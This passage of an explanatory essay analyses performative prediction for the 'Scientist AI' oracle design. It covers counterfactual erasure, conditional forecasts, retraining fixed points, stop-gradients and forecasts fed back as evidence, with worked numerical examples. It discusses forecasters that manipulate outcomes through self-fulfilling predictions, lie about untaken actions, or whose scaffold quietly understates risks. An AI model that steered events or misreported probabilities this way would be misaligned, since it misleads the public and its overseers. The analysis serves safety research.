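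The price is that the answer describes a world in which nobody heard it. Armstrong and O'Rourke show this in an experiment with 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, company number $i$ makes a profit of $26 - i$. If people do see it, the profit is 70 percent of that amount plus 60 percent of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6, a public forecast of 6 leads to a profit of

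$$0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8$$

They trained a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, using only the erased episodes. Its error went to zero in those episodes but not on public forecasts. They plot the errors without giving figures, but the formula can be used to calculate where the error on public forecasts should level off. A fully trained network always forecasts the profit a company would make if nobody saw the forecast, and the profit is 30 percent higher when the forecast is public. If all 26 companies come up equally often, the mean squared error is about 19, or a typical miss of 4.4 on profits that would range from 0 to 25 if the forecasts were unseen.

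For the same company, a public forecast of 10.5 would be correct, since 70 percent of 6 plus 60 percent of 10.5 is 10.5. A scaffold using the consistency condition would publish that number, but doing so would raise the company's profit by 4.5, more than twice the 1.8 caused by the inaccurate forecast.

For the struggling bank, the two methods can agree. If silence leaves the risk at 30 percent, the Oracle answers 30 percent, and that answer stays true once it is published. For the Covid wave, the Oracle answers 90 percent if the government would do nothing without a published forecast. Publishing that answer makes it false, but it gives the government the warning it needs, provided the government understands that 90 percent is the risk without publication. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question *top answer preserving* if its best answer stays best after the Oracle has given it. They say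 that if people always read an Oracle's answers, the worst questions to ask it are those where naming an unlikely outcome can make it likely.

The erasure design has practical limits. The automatic system can score only fully specified questions. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, doctors must test the treatment after an erasure, even though nobody has read the forecast. Nobody may put the same question to a second Oracle, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

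Merely asking the Predictor to suppose that nobody read its answer creates another problem. If a widely read forecast went unread, that would be evidence of something unusual, such as a power cut or a financial panic, and the Predictor may revise its view of the bank. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this because a random draw causes the erasure, so the erasure is not evidence about the bank. In theory, setting the output to silence with do(q) has the same effect.

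In 2025, LawZero proposed forecasting as though the answer had no effect. The 2026 design keeps this idea only in the guardrail, which compares the harm from giving an answer with the harm from giving none. The Predictor therefore still has to estimate what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

### Forecasts with conditions attached

The Covid forecaster can instead publish two forecasts, a 90 percent chance of a wave if the government does nothing and a 10 percent chance if it imposes distancing. Both remain correct whatever the government does after reading them. Boeken and colleagues give the similar example of climate scientists, who forecast temperatures separately for several levels of pollution.

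Conditional forecasts work if their conditions block all influence of the forecast on the event. There is also a proof that no weaker requirement guarantees a correct set of forecasts when an analyst knows only which variables can affect which others. In the Covid case, the forecast must affect the wave only through the government's decision. If people also stay at home because they have read "90 percent", the wave may be much less likely than 90 percent even when the government does nothing. The forecaster would then have to add people's behaviour to the conditions.

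For the bank run, the forecast would be conditional on how many depositors withdraw their money. The system could publish a 30 percent chance that the bank fails if most depositors keep their money in and a 95 percent chance if most withdraw it. Both forecasts are true, but a depositor can't use them to decide whether to withdraw, because she still has to guess what everyone else will do. Conditional forecasts are more useful to a regulator making a decision than to a crowd of people whose choices depend on one another's.

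The method fits the Scientist AI well in one respect. A forecaster whose pay depends on outcomes can lie about the action that nobody takes, as in the earlier example of the loan and the merger. The Predictor's loss compares its predictions with the posterior for both actions, so it would penalize this lie as much as any other error. Boeken and colleagues also point to Covid forecasters who kept to short horizons, so that new public health measures would have little time to take effect. This reduces the forecast's influence without requiring a theory of how people respond, but it rules out forecasts for next year.

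### Whether the scaffold now does the steering

A critic can object that this design only moves the steering from the Predictor to the scaffold. A scaffold that always publishes 30 percent for struggling banks, because fewer of them then fail, pushes events towards one outcome. Depositors can't tell whether the number came from a preference in the network or a rule in the code. Bengio and colleagues largely accept this objection. They say the whole system may be agentic even if the Predictor isn't, but that any agency in the scaffold is explicit.

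A regulator can read a one-line rule such as "publish the consistent forecast with the lowest predicted chance of failure", object to it, test it on hypothetical banks and have it changed without retraining anything. Nobody can yet do that with a preference spread over the weights of a large network.

The consistency condition also limits the rule's choices. Only one forecast for the shop satisfies it, so even a scaffold designed to save the shop couldn't do so by publishing a false forecast. But the paper allows approximate solutions, which can give the rule several forecasts to choose from. If the scaffold tolerates a mismatch of 5 percentage points, it can publish anything from 25 to about 42 percent. A rule that minimizes harm would always pick 25, which lowers the shop's chance of closing to 30 percent. The scaffold would then systematically understate risks, much like the newspaper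 that wanted a good score, but in order to reduce harm. The audit should therefore cover the size of the tolerance as well as the rule.

Auditing the code can't verify its inputs. The scaffold chooses using the Predictor's estimates of each forecast's effects, and Fornasiere and colleagues admit that getting these estimates right is still an open problem. They also worry about an incentive for the network to choose answers that come true. Training only on fixed values of $q$ is meant to remove that incentive, because the network never picks the value. The scaffold does look for answers that come true, but in code and after training has ended.

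Experience corrects these estimates only partly. Each event happens once, under one published forecast, so if the system tells depositors 30 percent, nobody finds out what 95 percent would have done to that bank. And small errors in the estimates can become large errors in the forecast. Suppose the response is a straight line with slope $\lambda < 1$, and the Predictor overestimates the event's probability by $\varepsilon$ at every value of $q$. The scaffold's consistent forecast is then too high by

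$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1 - \lambda}$$

For the shop, where the slope is 0.4, a 3-point error in the Predictor becomes a 5-point error in the published forecast. If the public is more suggestible, say $f(q) = 0.05 + 0.9q$, the correct forecast is 50 percent, but the same 3-point error makes the scaffold publish 80 percent. The event then happens with a probability of 77 percent. Anyone comparing the forecast with the results would find it only 3 points off, and would have no reason to suspect that it had raised the event's probability by 27 points.

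## Retraining on outcomes that earlier forecasts changed

A forecaster can change what people do even if it has nothing to gain and no skill at forecasting. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this with a game based on Newcomb's paradox, a philosophical puzzle about a choice that somebody has already predicted. Box A always holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI system has predicted that the player will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that she will take both. The contents can't change once she starts choosing, so taking both boxes always pays a dollar more. In the first of four studies, no AI was predicting anything, but 41 of 100 players gave up that dollar when the experimenters described the predictor as an AI, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel determined what Box B held.

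In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and learned the prediction and the result after each one. The system predicted "only Box B" every time for one group and "both boxes" every time for the other. Overall accuracy still rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent. The rise came from the "both boxes" group, where more and more players took both, reaching about 69 percent by the last round.

Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, but players may simply have learned to take the dollar, because Box B was always empty in that group and anyone who took it alone got nothing. Players might have learned the same thing if a random wheel had left the box empty five times, but the study had no such comparison group. The stakes were also small, and players saw each prediction only after choosing, unlike the readers of a published forecast. Either way, a fixed rule with nothing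 to gain changed people's behaviour in a way that made the rule more accurate.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes medical models that estimate a patient's risk of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. Suppose 80 percent of patients with some condition used to die, and a new treatment has cut this to 40 percent. A model trained on the old records still predicts 80 percent. If doctors withdraw treatment from everyone above 70 percent, and 95 percent of those patients die, the model will appear to have slightly underestimated the risk. If developers then retrain it on the new records, it will predict 95 percent. The forecast rises even though the model fits its data at every stage and receives no reward.

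### Retraining on last year's results

The Scientist AI's design allows a loop like the hospital's, because developers may add the results of published forecasts to the dataset for a later run. Bengio and colleagues point out that the Predictor gets no reward in the current run for manipulating that future data, but the hospital's loop didn't require manipulation.

The simplest version of the loop is naive retraining, which ignores the forecast's effect. Suppose developers publish one forecast for a large group of similar shops, count how many close that year, and publish that share as the next forecast. Each new forecast is then the old one's response:

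$$q_{t+1} = f(q_t)$$

For the small shops, with $f(q) = 0.2 + 0.4q$, repeated retraining moves a first forecast of 80 percent to 52 percent, then 40.8, then 36.3, and the forecasts gradually approach one third. Each round removes 60 percent of the remaining distance.

The table applies the same procedure to the other examples. For the bridge, the assumed chance of a jam falls linearly as the forecast rises, from 80 percent after a forecast of 10 percent to 20 percent after a forecast of 90 percent.

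| | First forecast | Second | Third | Fourth | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shops | 80% | 52% | 40.8% | 36.3% | 33.3% |
| Struggling banks | 40% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Struggling banks | 60% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Bridge | 90% | 20% | 72.5% | 33.1% | 50% |
| Covid wave | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% | never |

The two rows for the struggling banks describe identical banks and depositors. Only the first forecast differs, perhaps because one team's oldest records come from a calm decade and the other's from a crisis. That difference determines whether 30 or 95 percent of the banks fail from then on, although the final forecast is perfectly calibrated in both cases.

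A forecaster rewarded by the Brier rule would choose 95 percent from any starting point. Naive retraining ends at 95 percent only if it starts at 50 percent or above, and it doesn't favor that forecast over one that saves the banks.

The outcome can depend on earlier forecasts even without a sharp threshold. On the smooth bank-run curve that Oesterheld and colleagues use, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each be correct if published. Near 60 percent, the curve is steep enough that each round of retraining increases the forecast's distance from 60 percent by about 22 percent. A first forecast of 59 percent therefore drifts down to 10 percent, and one of 61 percent drifts up to 90 percent.

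Slow drift is hard to spot. Suppose the response is $f(q) = 0.05 + 0.9q$, so the only correct forecast is 50 percent. If the first forecast is 80 percent, ten rounds of naive retraining bring it down only to about 60 percent, yet no forecast along the way misses that year's result by more than 3 points.

### Keeping the old records

Bayesian updating keeps old evidence, and Bengio and colleagues specify that a later dataset contains the earlier one. If developers keep every record but ignore the forecast's effect, each forecast is an average over all the years so far. Suppose the first dataset holds one year of shop records with a closure rate of 80 percent, and each later year adds the same number of records. The forecasts then run 80, 66, 59.5 and 55.5 percent. The forecast takes 100 rounds to fall to 36.6 percent, about the level that developers who use only the latest year reach in three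 rounds.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, derives this pattern for language models that developers retrain on a mixture of real text and the models' own output. The result carries over to the shops, because their response is also a mixture:

$$0.2 + 0.4q = 0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.4 \times q$$

The fixed rate of one third, which the forecast can't change, has a weight of 0.6, and the forecast itself has a weight of 0.4. If each round of retraining uses only the latest records, the error after $t$ rounds is proportional to $0.4^t$. If each round uses all the records, the error shrinks roughly like $t^{-0.6}$, so the total number of rounds must more than triple to halve the error.

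Including older records can also change the level at which the bank forecast settles. Suppose 30 percent of struggling banks have failed in each of ten years, and a recession then raises this to 60 percent for one year. If developers use only the latest year, they publish a forecast of 60 percent, which starts bank runs, and the forecast rises to 95 percent and stays there. If they average all eleven years, they publish about 33 percent, which doesn't start runs, and the failure rate returns to normal once the recession ends.

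But averaging over all past years can also prolong a bad outcome. Suppose that after ten years of bank runs, a temporary government guarantee holds failures at 20 percent for a year. Developers who use only the latest year publish a forecast of 20 percent, and the runs don't return when the guarantee expires. Developers who average all the years publish 88 percent, and the runs resume.

### When retraining leads to one answer

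Perdomo and colleagues call a predictor *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own publication produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a single forecast is stable exactly when it is correct once published. The shops have one stable forecast, one third, and the struggling banks have two stable forecasts, 30 percent and 95 percent. The newspaper's best-scoring forecast for the shop was zero, which isn't stable because the newspaper would see 20 percent of such shops close after publishing it and would retrain to 20 percent.

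The best-known guarantee for retraining also comes from Perdomo and colleagues. As Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, restate it, retraining converges to a unique stable model if

$$\rho = \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma} < 1$$

$\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount. The loss must curve upwards by at least $\gamma$ everywhere, and $\beta$ limits how quickly its slope can change as the model or the data change. For a single Brier forecast, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both equal 2 and cancel, so the condition requires only that the slope of the response function be between −1 and 1. In the shops example the slope is 0.4, so each round multiplies the remaining error by at most 0.4.

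The struggling banks' failure rate jumps when the forecast reaches 50 percent, so no finite $\varepsilon$ describes them. Retraining still settles on one of two stable forecasts. The Covid wave also has a jump, but it has no stable forecast, so retraining alternates between forecasts forever.

Jumps like these are likely wherever people act on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo give the example of Wisconsin public schools, which offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. They cite evidence that the students' actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

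### Stop-gradients and the choice of fixed point

The same fixed points appear when a network's forecast changes gradually during training. Treating the shop's chance of closing as a constant in each training step led to the correct forecast of one third, whereas including the forecast's effect on that chance in the gradient led to a forecast of zero. Treutlein and Hudson show in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that this result holds generally.

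Treutlein and Hudson describe a forecaster with two parts. One part adjusts the forecast to match a belief about the event, and the other adjusts the belief to match what would happen after that forecast. If the forecast would be wrong once published, at least one part can still improve its own result. Treutlein and Hudson suggest that training on historical data could produce such a forecaster, because it gains nothing by influencing the world when the outcomes are already recorded. The Scientist AI also trains on completed records.

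A stop-gradient removes any incentive to bring about the easier outcome, but when two forecasts would both be correct, the one the system reaches still depends on where it starts and how it searches. Treutlein and Hudson think such a forecaster could be safer if only one fixed point exists and it is safe, or if fixed points reached by chance are usually safe. The example of the struggling banks meets neither condition. If the first forecast were equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, half of the starting points would lead to runs.

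Small training steps have an advantage over full retraining when people react strongly against a forecast. Suppose each extra point in a traffic forecast leads drivers to change their plans enough to lower the chance of a jam by 1.5 points, a slope of -1.5. Full retraining then overshoots the fixed point by more each time, but small steps towards the observed result settle there. Small steps converge locally whenever the slope is below 1, however negative it is.

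This depends on the training method. If developers tried forecasts at random and reinforced those that scored well, they would again reward forecasts for their effect on the event, and the system would learn to predict the bank run.

### When no single forecast is stable

Farina and Perdomo address the missing fixed points by allowing a mixture of models. A forecaster's *regret* is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight, with both judged on the outcomes that actually occurred. A method has *no regret* if its average regret per round shrinks to zero. They prove that if developers run any such method and then pick one of its past versions at random for each use, the mixture is approximately stable, meaning that no single replacement would have fitted the resulting data noticeably better. They assume nothing about how the public reacts.

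Retraining on all the data so far is one such method for the Brier loss. Suppose the developers of the Covid forecast start with one season of records in which the chance of a wave was 90 percent, and add each new season to the data. Their forecasts run 90, 50, 37, 50, 42, 50 and 44 percent, and approach 50. The government acts in about half the seasons, so waves occur about half the time. A constant forecast of 50 percent would have had a loss of 0.25 per season on those outcomes, and the developers' average loss approaches 0.25 too. Under naive retraining on the latest season, the forecast alternates between 90 and 10 percent and has a loss of 0.73 every season.

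The forecasts therefore match the long-run record, since they stay near 50 percent and waves come in half the seasons. But each forecast is wrong by about 40 points for its own season, because the true chance is always either 10 or 90 percent. Treutlein and Hudson use a stricter definition of regret, which compares the forecaster with an expert who knows the true chance each round. They prove that a forecaster has no regret in this sense only if its average error shrinks to zero. The Covid forecaster doesn't meet this standard, because its error stays near 40 points.

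Mixtures matter more for large models than for a single number. Farina and Perdomo cite a recent proof that finding one stable model can be computationally intractable when the model's influence is strong, even if the public's reaction has no jumps. They also think their result explains why common training methods prevent runaway feedback, which is fair if "runaway" means that retraining never stops changing the model. But a forecast of 95 percent for the struggling banks also has no regret, since 95 percent of them fail and no other fixed number would have fitted better.

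### When forecasts outweigh everything else

Hardt asks what happens when a model's influence is larger than every other influence on the outcome. His example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and shows those with high predictions more prominently. He assumes that the average result is a *stable signal*, such as the quality of the video, plus the prediction multiplied by a feedback strength $b$. For a single number, with stable part $s$, retraining gives

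$$q_{t+1} = \frac{s + b\,q_t}{1+\delta}$$

Developers choose $\delta$, a penalty on large predictions. Without the penalty, retraining converges only if the feedback strength $b$ lies between −1 and 1. A large enough penalty makes retraining converge for any $b$, to predictions proportional to the stable signal. Hardt concludes that even if clicks depend 90 percent on a platform's own ranking and 10 percent on quality, repeated retraining will eventually settle on quality.

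The penalty preserves the ranking of the videos but distorts the numbers, as Hardt acknowledges. The distortion is acceptable when deciding which video to show first, but it is a serious problem for a probability. With $\delta = 1$, the shop forecast settles at 12.5 percent while 25 percent of the shops close. Oesterheld and colleagues reject such penalties because they make a forecaster misreport the probabilities even of events it can't influence. The Scientist AI's requirement that only the posterior minimize the loss would also exclude these penalties.

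Hardt also shows how to find the correct forecast after only two rounds of retraining. The shop forecasts went from 80 to 52 to 40.8 percent, so the first change was −28 points and the second −11.2. Their ratio gives the feedback strength, 0.4. Subtracting 0.4 times the first forecast from the second leaves a stable part of 0.2, so the correct forecast is $0.2/(1-0.4)$, or one third.

For the struggling banks, this calculation is badly wrong. The forecasts went from 60 to 95 to 95 percent, so the changes were 35 points and then zero. The result implies that forecasts have no influence and that 95 percent of the banks would fail anyway. Hardt's model doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the reaction follows a straight line, which allows at most one correct forecast unless every forecast is correct. The theorem shows that retraining can converge even when feedback is strong, but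 its main setting excludes cases where a forecast of a run and a forecast of no run could each prove correct.

### Errors that carry over from earlier rounds

So far each forecast has matched the previous year's true rate exactly. Real datasets are finite, so each retraining adds some random error to the forecast, and that error changes the outcomes that follow. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, work out how much uncertainty builds up. They split the error after each retraining into the error from the latest sample and the lasting effect of errors in earlier forecasts.

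For a straight-line response with slope $\lambda$, if each sample adds variance $\sigma^2$, the total variance settles at

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\lambda^2}$$

With the shops' slope of 0.4, the typical error is only 9 percent larger than an estimate based on the latest sample alone. With the slope of 0.9, it is 2.3 times as large as that estimate. At the higher slope, if developers observe 400 events a year at rates near 50 percent, they would estimate a typical error of 2.5 points from the sample alone, but the forecast typically misses the stable value by about 5.7 points. An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval around the forecast would contain the stable value only about 61 percent of the time.

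Gao and colleagues find the same kind of overconfidence in experiments with synthetic data, a simulation based on a study of school students, and *self-evolving* language-model systems, which help produce their own training data. In the language-model systems, a component called a router determines which responses the system samples, and those responses help train the next router. Ordinary confidence intervals covered the stable router much less often than they should have, although they covered the result of a single round at nearly the intended rate. In another simulation with stronger feedback, repeated retraining didn't fix the problem. The corrected intervals for the stable value require conditions like those of Perdomo and colleagues, so they don't apply to bank runs with two stable forecasts.

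This matters for the Scientist AI because its guardrail is supposed to be cautious where evidence is thin. An exact posterior would account for an early error's influence on all the later records. A network that treats those records as independent would be too confident, even if its average forecast were right.

### Whether modelling its own influence frees the Predictor

The developers in these examples ignored the effect of their forecasts, whereas the Predictor has to estimate what would happen under each possible forecast. If its estimates are accurate, the shops need no retraining, because the scaffold can find the consistent forecast of one third immediately. The banks can also escape a long series of runs in one step if the scaffold's rule selects the 30 percent forecast over the 95 percent one.

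This requires the Predictor to know what would happen after a forecast that it hasn't published for years. Suppose the records support two explanations for the failures. Either the banks are weak and 95 percent fail whatever anyone publishes, or the forecasts are causing runs and only 30 percent would fail after a low forecast. Let $w$ be the posterior probability of the first explanation. The Predictor's estimate for any forecast below 50 percent is then

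$$0.95w + 0.3(1-w) = 0.3 + 0.65w$$

A low forecast can pass the consistency test only if this estimate is below 50 percent, which requires $w$ to be less than about 0.31. At $w = 0.2$, the scaffold can publish a forecast of 43 percent. Although that forecast is too high, it is enough to end the runs, and only 30 percent of the banks fail. The next dataset then almost rules out the first explanation, and the following forecast is close to 30 percent.

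At $w = 0.5$, the only consistent forecast is 95 percent. If the system publishes it, 95 percent of the banks fail. Both explanations predicted this rate, so updating on the new records by Bayes' rule leaves $w$ at 0.5, and the next run produces the same forecast. The Predictor still correctly reports an even chance that the system's own forecasts are causing the failures.

Old records are more useful to this Predictor than they were to the developers who averaged them. If the dataset still contains similar banks that received milder forecasts and mostly survived, they are evidence against the first explanation, so $w$ starts out low.

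The guardrail can also break this cycle. Suppose depositors stay calm when the system publishes nothing, and the designers set the guardrail to withhold any forecast that would raise the log-odds of failure by more than 1. At $w = 0.5$, the Predictor gives a 62.5 percent chance of failure if the forecast is withheld and 95 percent if it is published, a difference of 2.4 in log-odds. The guardrail withholds the forecast, only 30 percent of the banks fail, and the next dataset shows that the runs were avoidable. At $w = 0.9$, the Predictor gives an 88.5 percent chance of failure even if the forecast is withheld. The difference is only 0.9, so the guardrail releases the forecast and the runs continue.

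## Reading its own past forecasts as evidence

The records for a later training run include the system's old forecasts and the outcomes that followed. A Predictor trained on those records could treat an old forecast as fresh evidence about a bank. It could also misjudge how much the forecast changed what happened to the bank.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the Predictor starts from even odds, takes its data into account, and gives a bank a 70 percent chance of being insolvent. The system publishes this figure, which turns up in a later dataset as somebody's opinion. An independent analyst who also started from even odds would need evidence favouring insolvency by 7 to 3 to arrive at 70 percent. If the Predictor mistakes the old forecast for such a report, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds:

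$$\frac{7}{3}\times\frac{7}{3}=\frac{49}{9}, \quad\text{a probability of } 84.5\%$$

A second copy of the report raises the estimate to 92.7 percent, although nobody has checked the bank again. If the system instead publishes the 84.5 percent and the next run reads it as evidence in the same way, the estimate rises to 96.7 percent.

The right response is to leave the estimate at 70 percent. Let $F$ be the event that the system published 70 percent, and $D$ the data from which it computed that number. Given those data, the system would have published the same number whether or not the bank was insolvent:

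$$P(F \mid \text{insolvent}, D) = P(F \mid \text{sound}, D)$$

Once the Predictor has $D$, the forecast is therefore not evidence for either answer. The exact posterior reflects this if its causal models describe where the forecast came from. Two features of the design by Bengio and colleagues help. A later dataset contains all of the earlier one, so the later Predictor has $D$. In their formal language, the name of each published forecast also includes the training run, the question and the context in which someone asked it.

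An old forecast can still contain information that the dataset lacks. For example, a user may have pasted a bank's confidential accounts into the question. If those accounts never reach the dataset, the published forecast is the only trace of them, and the Predictor should give it some weight.

### Where source labels fall short

Contextualization, which records each claim with its source and date, lets the Predictor recognize a forecast that still carries the system's name. The dates also help because Bengio and colleagues restrict the causal models so that a cause never has a later date than its effect. An analyst's warning from February therefore can't have repeated a forecast from March, though a warning from April might have.

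Labels don't help when people repeat a forecast without attribution. Suppose ten newspapers repeat the system's forecast about the bank without mentioning the system. Each record correctly names the newspaper. But if the Predictor counts all ten as independent reports, each with odds of 7 to 3, its estimate rises from 70 to 99.99 percent.

An exact posterior would move much less. Suppose a newspaper that investigates for itself warns about 70 percent of insolvent banks and 30 percent of sound ones, while one that copies the system always warns. If the Predictor starts with even odds that all ten investigated or all ten copied, their warnings raise its estimate only to 70.6 percent. Ten newspapers that had investigated for themselves would seldom all agree, so copying explains the unanimity better. A network that only approximates the posterior may miss this, because it has to consider how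 the reports are related as well as what each one claims.

Reports from people whom the forecast has persuaded are harder to discount. An analyst may read the forecast, come to believe it, and write a report in her own words, perhaps after checking some of the bank's loans. The label on her report is accurate but doesn't show how much of her opinion came from the system. If there is an even chance that she simply adopted the forecast, her warning should raise the estimate from 70 percent to about 75 percent, while a fully independent warning would raise it to 84.5 percent.

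Other AI systems cause the same difficulty on a larger scale. If developers train a chatbot on web pages containing the forecast, it may repeat the warning to thousands of users, some of whom will post it online. A label can show the chatbot and the date, but not which web page the chatbot's answer came from.

Bengio and colleagues expect facts to be the best explanation of most of what people write, since a single fact can account for similar claims from many sources. A widely read forecast can do the same, which weakens this assumption of the design. As more people rely on the system, their agreement with it becomes less useful as evidence that it was right.

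### Training on what models have written

Other researchers have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which developers collect a model's output from the internet and train the next model on it. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, assume that each round adds $m$ examples labelled by people and $k$ examples labelled by the latest model. The labels don't affect the things they describe, so any drift comes from the records alone. (Forecasts about shops are different, because they help determine which shops close.)

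Their illustration uses photographs of women who could be either doctors or nurses. Suppose two thirds of 3,000 such pictures are labeled "nurse", and nothing in a picture shows which label is correct. A model that always gives the most likely answer will label every new picture "nurse". After 3,000 more pictures, the share labeled "nurse" in the records is 83 percent, and after another 3,000 it is 89 percent. A model that instead assigns "nurse" to a random two thirds of the new pictures keeps the share at 67 percent.

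Taori and Hashimoto call a training method *consistently calibrated* if the models it produces add at most a small amount $\delta$ to whatever bias their training data contain. They prove that the total drift then never exceeds

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

If the model labels nine of every ten new examples, an error of 1 percentage point can grow to at most 10 points, however many rounds follow.

They also ran three experiments. The drift stayed small in an image-classification task with unbalanced labels, but gender bias grew considerably in a task of labelling people's roles in photographs. In text generation, toxicity and repetition grew over time, but much less when the model sampled its words at random than when it searched for the most probable text. Calibrated models that behave like samplers were therefore more stable than models that gave their top answer, which amplified bias.

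This is encouraging for a system that publishes probabilities, because "40 percent" conveys uncertainty that a single label omits. But readers often drop that uncertainty when they repeat a forecast. A newspaper may turn a 70 percent forecast into "the bank is probably insolvent", and a later summary may drop "probably". The records then present the most likely answer as fact, although the system published only a probability.

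Sampling also makes the Predictor overconfident, even though it keeps the estimate correct on average. With an even prior, the Predictor gave a fourth late-filing bank an 80 percent chance of insolvency after the first three all proved insolvent. Suppose a program then invents more late filers one at a time, drawing each result from the current estimate, and the Predictor updates on each as if it were a real bank. The estimate fluctuates at first, then settles on one insolvency rate, and the Predictor becomes almost certain of that rate. A standard result for this kind of process, known as Pólya's urn, gives a 1 in 16 chance that the rate is below 50 percent. The average over many repetitions is still 80 percent, but a guardrail would lose the caution justified by having only three real records.

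Hardt calculates how much real text is needed to correct an error that a language model keeps feeding back into its own training data. With unlimited data in each round, a mixture containing 10 percent real text removes a tenth of the remaining error each round. The share of real text can shrink over time if it doesn't shrink too fast. With shares of one half, one third, one quarter and so on, the error eventually disappears, but with shares of one half, one quarter, one eighth and so on, 29 percent of it remains. With no real text, the error never shrinks. Hardt also cites studies in which repeated training on finite samples of generated text did worse than this, because the models lost parts of the original distribution.

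How much of this applies to the Scientist AI depends on whether its records are labelled with their source. A record that a program called a picture "nurse" is true whatever the picture shows, so a correctly labelled record needn't change the Predictor's estimate of what the picture shows. Unlabelled records resemble those in these studies. Hardt's reassurance about real data also assumes that the model can't influence the source of the data. New records about banks are real, but they don't meet this condition if forecasts have influenced which banks failed.

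### Mistaking an action for evidence

A model can also be misled by its own output within a single series of decisions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) studies sequence models, which predict the next item in a series from the earlier ones, as language models do.

Their smallest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. From records of this game, a model correctly learns that the box the expert opens contains the prize. The model then has to choose a box without being told where the prize is, so it picks one at random. If it picks box 1, it then assigns probability 1 to the prize being there, because the prize was in box 1 every time the expert opened that box. The correct probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a *self-delusion*.

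They then simulate five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. An expert who can identify the best machine plays it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. A model has to imitate the expert without that information. Let $\theta$ be the best machine, $a$ the machine the model plays and $o$ the result. Reading its own choice as evidence, the model updates its beliefs by

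$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

Suppose the model plays machine 3 and loses. The expert would play machine 3 six times as often if it were the best machine than if another were, so a model that treats its own choice as the expert's multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best, rather than any given alternative, by 6. The loss should divide those odds by 3, so they double overall, and the model becomes more confident in machine 3 after losing on it. In two of the three 20-round runs that Ortega and colleagues show, the model mostly played a wrong machine.

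The fix is to treat the model's past choices as interventions, which removes the term $P(a \mid \theta)$, so the model learns only from the results of its choices. With this change, the model ended up mostly choosing the best machine in all three runs.

As with the newspaper and the cafés, a Predictor might mistakenly treat the system's own pessimistic forecast as evidence that somebody had seen weaknesses in the bank's accounts. Treating the forecast as do(q) blocks this inference but still lets the Predictor learn from what happened to the bank afterwards.

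Ortega and colleagues point out that ordinary updating is harmless when the model has access to everything that influenced the choice. This applies to a later Predictor that has all the data behind an old forecast. If the forecast drew on accounts missing from the dataset, treating the forecast as an intervention discards real information about the bank but avoids counting anything twice.

To avoid reading its own past forecasts as evidence, the model must distinguish its own outputs from everyone else's. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating an item and its intervened version as different symbols. The drawback is that three yes-or-no items then have 64 possible histories instead of 8. They warn that if a language model's text enters a web corpus as ordinary text, training on that corpus will only confirm the model's biases. The do(q) notation gives the Scientist AI such a separate symbol,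 but only for outputs that its developers can identify.

Evaluating an intervention also requires a causal model, and Ortega and colleagues find no general way to learn one from recorded demonstrations. If an expert is available during training, an AI can make its own choice and then learn what the expert would have done, which old records can't show. More records don't help, because the expert's choices were influenced by information that nobody recorded, so developers have to add hypotheses about it. The Scientist AI's prior over causal models supplies such hypotheses, but there still has to be a way to choose between them.

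### When more records don't help

Past records may not show whether struggling banks would have failed anyway or failed because gloomy forecasts caused runs. If the system has always published a 95 percent chance of failure, both explanations predict the same failures, so even a million records would not change the prior odds between them.

The prior's preference for short theories may then determine which explanation the Predictor favors. If describing how depositors react to forecasts takes three extra bits, that explanation starts at odds of 1 to 8 against the theory that forecasts have no effect. The Predictor will give the no-effect theory a probability of 89 percent, and these records will never change that. The penalty could be smaller if other records show depositors reacting to newspaper warnings, because the leading theories would then already include the reaction.

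Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that this problem arises more generally. They study *predicting from predictions*, in which a second model estimates a person's outcome from their features and the forecast they received. If a fixed formula computes the forecast from the features, everyone with the same features receives the same forecast, so no one can use the records to separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the features.

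A test of this used 200,000 records with real features from census data and simulated outcomes. When the original forecasts came from a fixed linear formula, the second model attributed the whole outcome to the forecast. When the forecasting formula changed, it made larger errors than a model that ignored forecasts. Simply adding old forecasts to the training data can therefore make predictions worse. A 2023 survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, also titled *Performative Prediction*, describes this as an important obstacle in practice.

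### Withholding forecasts at random

The system could break the tie by occasionally publishing nothing. Suppose a random draw selects 20 struggling banks, the system withholds its forecasts for them, and 6 of the 20 fail. If failures happen anyway, the chance of each failure is 0.95. If the forecasts cause them, it is 0.3 without a forecast. These results favour the causal explanation by

$$\left(\frac{0.3}{0.95}\right)^{6} \times \left(\frac{0.7}{0.05}\right)^{14} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{13}$$

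or about ten trillion to one. Each surviving bank multiplies the odds by 14, while each failure divides them by only about 3. Far fewer than 20 banks would usually be enough. If the Predictor gives a 90 percent probability to the theory that forecasts have no effect, two surviving banks reduce it to about 4 percent. The scaffold could then publish a low forecast that passes its consistency test, and the runs would stop.

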